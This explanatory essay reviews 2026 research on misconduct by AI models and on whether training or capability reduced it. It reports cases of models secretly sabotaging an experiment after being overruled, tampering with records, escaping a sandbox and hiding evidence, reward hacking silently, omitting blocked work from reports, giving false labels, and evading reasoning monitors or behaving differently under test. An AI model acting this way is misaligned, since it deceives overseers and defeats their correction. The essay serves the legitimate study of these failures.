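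Claude's own intelligence contributed to this result. Sonnet 4 wrote the advice, compared each answer with the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The model could already improve a poor answer when someone gave it the right text and told it to compare the two, but it began to follow that text in its own behavior only after developers trained it on the rewritten answers.

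The zero scores of the released models are harder to interpret. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on situations much like the tests, so their scores partly reflect that training. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which also scored zero on the tests but had not been trained on situations like them. Opus 4.5 is better evidence of a general improvement, though Anthropic had also changed many other parts of its training.

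To test the effect of ability, researchers could give the same safety training to models of very different ability. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Their study shows that training alone can produce most of the fall, but greater ability may also have helped. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards hacking.

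### Fewer destructive actions

Opus 4.5 had stopped blackmailing people, but it could evidently still do a good deal of damage through carelessness. It failed one of Anthropic's tests of destructive actions 25.0% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises these figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview.

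The 0.8% also applies only to that test. In another test, Anthropic replayed sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent, with the start of the model's response already written. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%.

Mythos Preview was both more capable than the Opus models and trained differently, so either or both differences could explain the fall between generations. Changes during Mythos Preview's own development give a better clue. In one test of an early version, a simulated user asked it to escape from a sealed-off computer and notify a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Early versions also occasionally broke a rule and hid the evidence, for example by keeping a change out of a project's history. All the most severe incidents came before Anthropic's most effective training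 against such behaviour, and Anthropic saw none as severe in the final version.

This favours training over ability as the explanation, because even the early versions were capable enough to break out of the sealed computer. The comparison is less controlled than the one with Sonnet 4, because other parts of the model's training may have changed between versions. The attempts at concealment also occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so limited testing of the final version could have missed them.

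Anthropic's researchers found that strengthening patterns of internal activity associated with caution and perfectionism made the model deliberate more and do less damage. Strengthening patterns associated with being relaxed had the opposite effect. This suggests that the model did some of the damage because it didn't stop to think about dangers it could have recognised.

The improvement did not extend to every kind of recklessness. In Anthropic's later security exercise, Mythos 5 did far worse than the older Opus 4.6.

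### Whether failures fall as ability rises

OpenAI's models have not improved steadily either. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Forkast's examples from the system card include GPT-5.6 Sol running a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user had not named, and writing in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it had not. According to OpenAI, the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The models became more capable throughout this period, so capability alone does not easily explain why the misconduct first increased and then decreased.

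Differences between developers support the same conclusion. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of reward hacking with 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

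Such a ranking cannot show how much of the gap comes from ability, because the models also differ in training. The rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra, which slightly predates the model that scored 0.8%, cheated far more in the tests by Phan and colleagues unless someone told it not to.

A more direct approach is to measure what happens during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for calculating which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. If the framework works on the largest models, developers could learn why a failure was becoming rarer instead of inferring the reason from finished models.

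### Penalties that hide a failure

Training against a failure can also teach a model to stop mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Suppose the model attempts the billing problem twice, both times returning the expected date without fixing the program, but mentions this in its reasoning only once. If the penalty depends on the reasoning, the attempt that mentions the shortcut scores lower, and training makes the model more likely to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

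*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model began with 1,000 hacks, 112 of them silent, and the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, it would end with 1,260 hacks, about 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while the hacks it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who judged progress by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would still have seen a large improvement.

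In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The experiment was small and did not contribute to any released model, so it does not show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

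The experiment supports Cold Takes' worry about penalising only the deception that people catch. The model would not have needed to plan this, because silent attempts scored better.

A failure may also change form without an obvious cause. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, but in two they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a billing agent with this fault couldn't open the old invoices, it might test its repair on the few it could find and report that the work was done, without mentioning the ones it couldn't open.

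Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A company that judged the models only by their actions might never have noticed the problem, because an agent can leave something out of its report without doing anything improper to the files.

### Misconduct that remained in 2026

While blackmail was disappearing from Anthropic's tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for misconduct that training had not yet removed. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they placed models from several companies in simulated jobs and searched for situations in which the models behaved badly.

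In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself, but its project leader overruled it. Gemini then replaced a file so that the training would run normally but change nothing, and reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved file. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Other models often interfered too, but almost always told the team.

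In another case, a founder who was closing his company had paid himself $35,000 and asked the agent to remove the payment from the records. GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it never mentioned fraud. In others it recognised the fraud and refused, or went too far the other way by sending warnings to the investors from the founder's laptop. In a third case, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee reveal a company's misleading safety claims after the company had blocked the model from revealing them itself.

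The remaining case concerns models that grade other models, which developers increasingly use in training. The grader read records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always "no". When told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered "yes" 85.6% of the time. When told that a "yes" would be used this way instead, it answered "yes" only 16.7% of the time. Even when the graders could decline to answer, Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 4.4% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%.

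Successive Opus models show no steady decline across the four situations:

| Model | Interfered with an experiment | Tampered with records | Gave a false label | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | – | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62.2% | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83.3% | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74.4% | 0 of 20 |

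The numbers are rough, since even a model that did nothing wrong in 20 runs could plausibly have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 16%. The researchers also adjusted some situations until particular models, including Opus 4.5, misbehaved, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. The labelling results are more reliable because the researchers kept the records the same and changed only the stated consequence.

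Lynch and colleagues found that models generally helped with fraud because they had not recognized the harm. The graders that gave false labels usually recognized that Sonnet had refused, but they mislabeled the refusal to protect it because they considered it right. By their own standards the false label was a success, so greater intelligence alone would not have given them a reason to avoid it. Training a model to reason about ethics may even encourage this kind of interference, though nobody has shown that it did so here.

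### Descriptions that help to cause a failure

Reading about a failure can make a model more likely to commit it, although the argument about known failures assumes that reading about it helps the model avoid it. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on artificial documents about Claude. Some documents described Claude as a model that reward hacks and others as one that does not, but none demonstrated a hack.

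Models trained on the first kind flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests in coding tasks. Models trained on the second kind did these things less often or about as often as before. Post-training methods that developers already used then eliminated the test tampering and the deceptive reasoning, although slight differences remained in some versions.

A model learns from a description of this kind both that a failure exists and what sort of character Claude is. If it is then trained to play Claude, it may act accordingly. Anthropic explains the blackmail similarly. In a statement that Palat quotes, the company traces it to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

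Kutasov and colleagues tested the reverse effect by training models on fiction about AIs that behave well. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described the AI's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. Training on these stories and on documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

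These results show that texts about AI can change how a model behaves. They are weaker evidence that hostile stories caused the original blackmail, because stories about good AIs might have reduced it regardless of the cause. A stronger test would be to pre-train two models whose data differed only in whether it included the hostile stories. The researchers are also unsure whether the emotional maturity of their characters mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

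Developers could remove descriptions of AI misconduct from the training data, but the model would then know less about the failures it is supposed to avoid. Adding better examples instead keeps that knowledge. But training on documents can backfire, as it did when Jose and Stastny's documents presented reward hacking as acceptable.

### Tests that models recognise

A low rate of misbehaviour on a safety test is less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented its awareness of being tested, the model resorted to blackmail in about 7% of runs, as Lynch and colleagues report. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, though it still avoided blackmail in most runs.

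The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of the runs, and misbehaves at rate *t* when it does and *u* when it does not, then

measured rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

If a model suspects a test in 90% of test cases, and fails in none of those but in 7% of the others, the measured failure rate would be 0.7%. In real work, where the model would seldom suspect a test, the rate would be close to 7%.

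However, a model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion made no clear difference. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. A test score can therefore overstate or understate how well a model behaves outside tests.

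Newer models seem to think about tests more. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores from a newer model mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become more misleading and the dangers greater. That inference is reasonable if models behave better when they suspect a test, but it is uncertain because suspicion has made them behave worse in other cases.

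In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explaining that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training. A model cannot have practised on those, although it may still recognise them as tests.

Reading a model's reasoning has become a less reliable check. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, mostly when researchers told it to try. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

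Some experiments are still useful even if the model suspects it is being tested. In the labelling experiment, every version of the prompt was about equally artificial, so suspicion alone is unlikely to explain why Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when one sentence changed. Such comparisons can show what influences a model, but not how often it would misbehave in real use.

Developers need records of real use for that. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In most of its responses, a model has no reason to try, so this figure isn't directly comparable to a rate from a test designed to tempt it. The figure also includes only the attempts the monitor caught, and the monitor that later reviewed Mythos 5 missed a lot.
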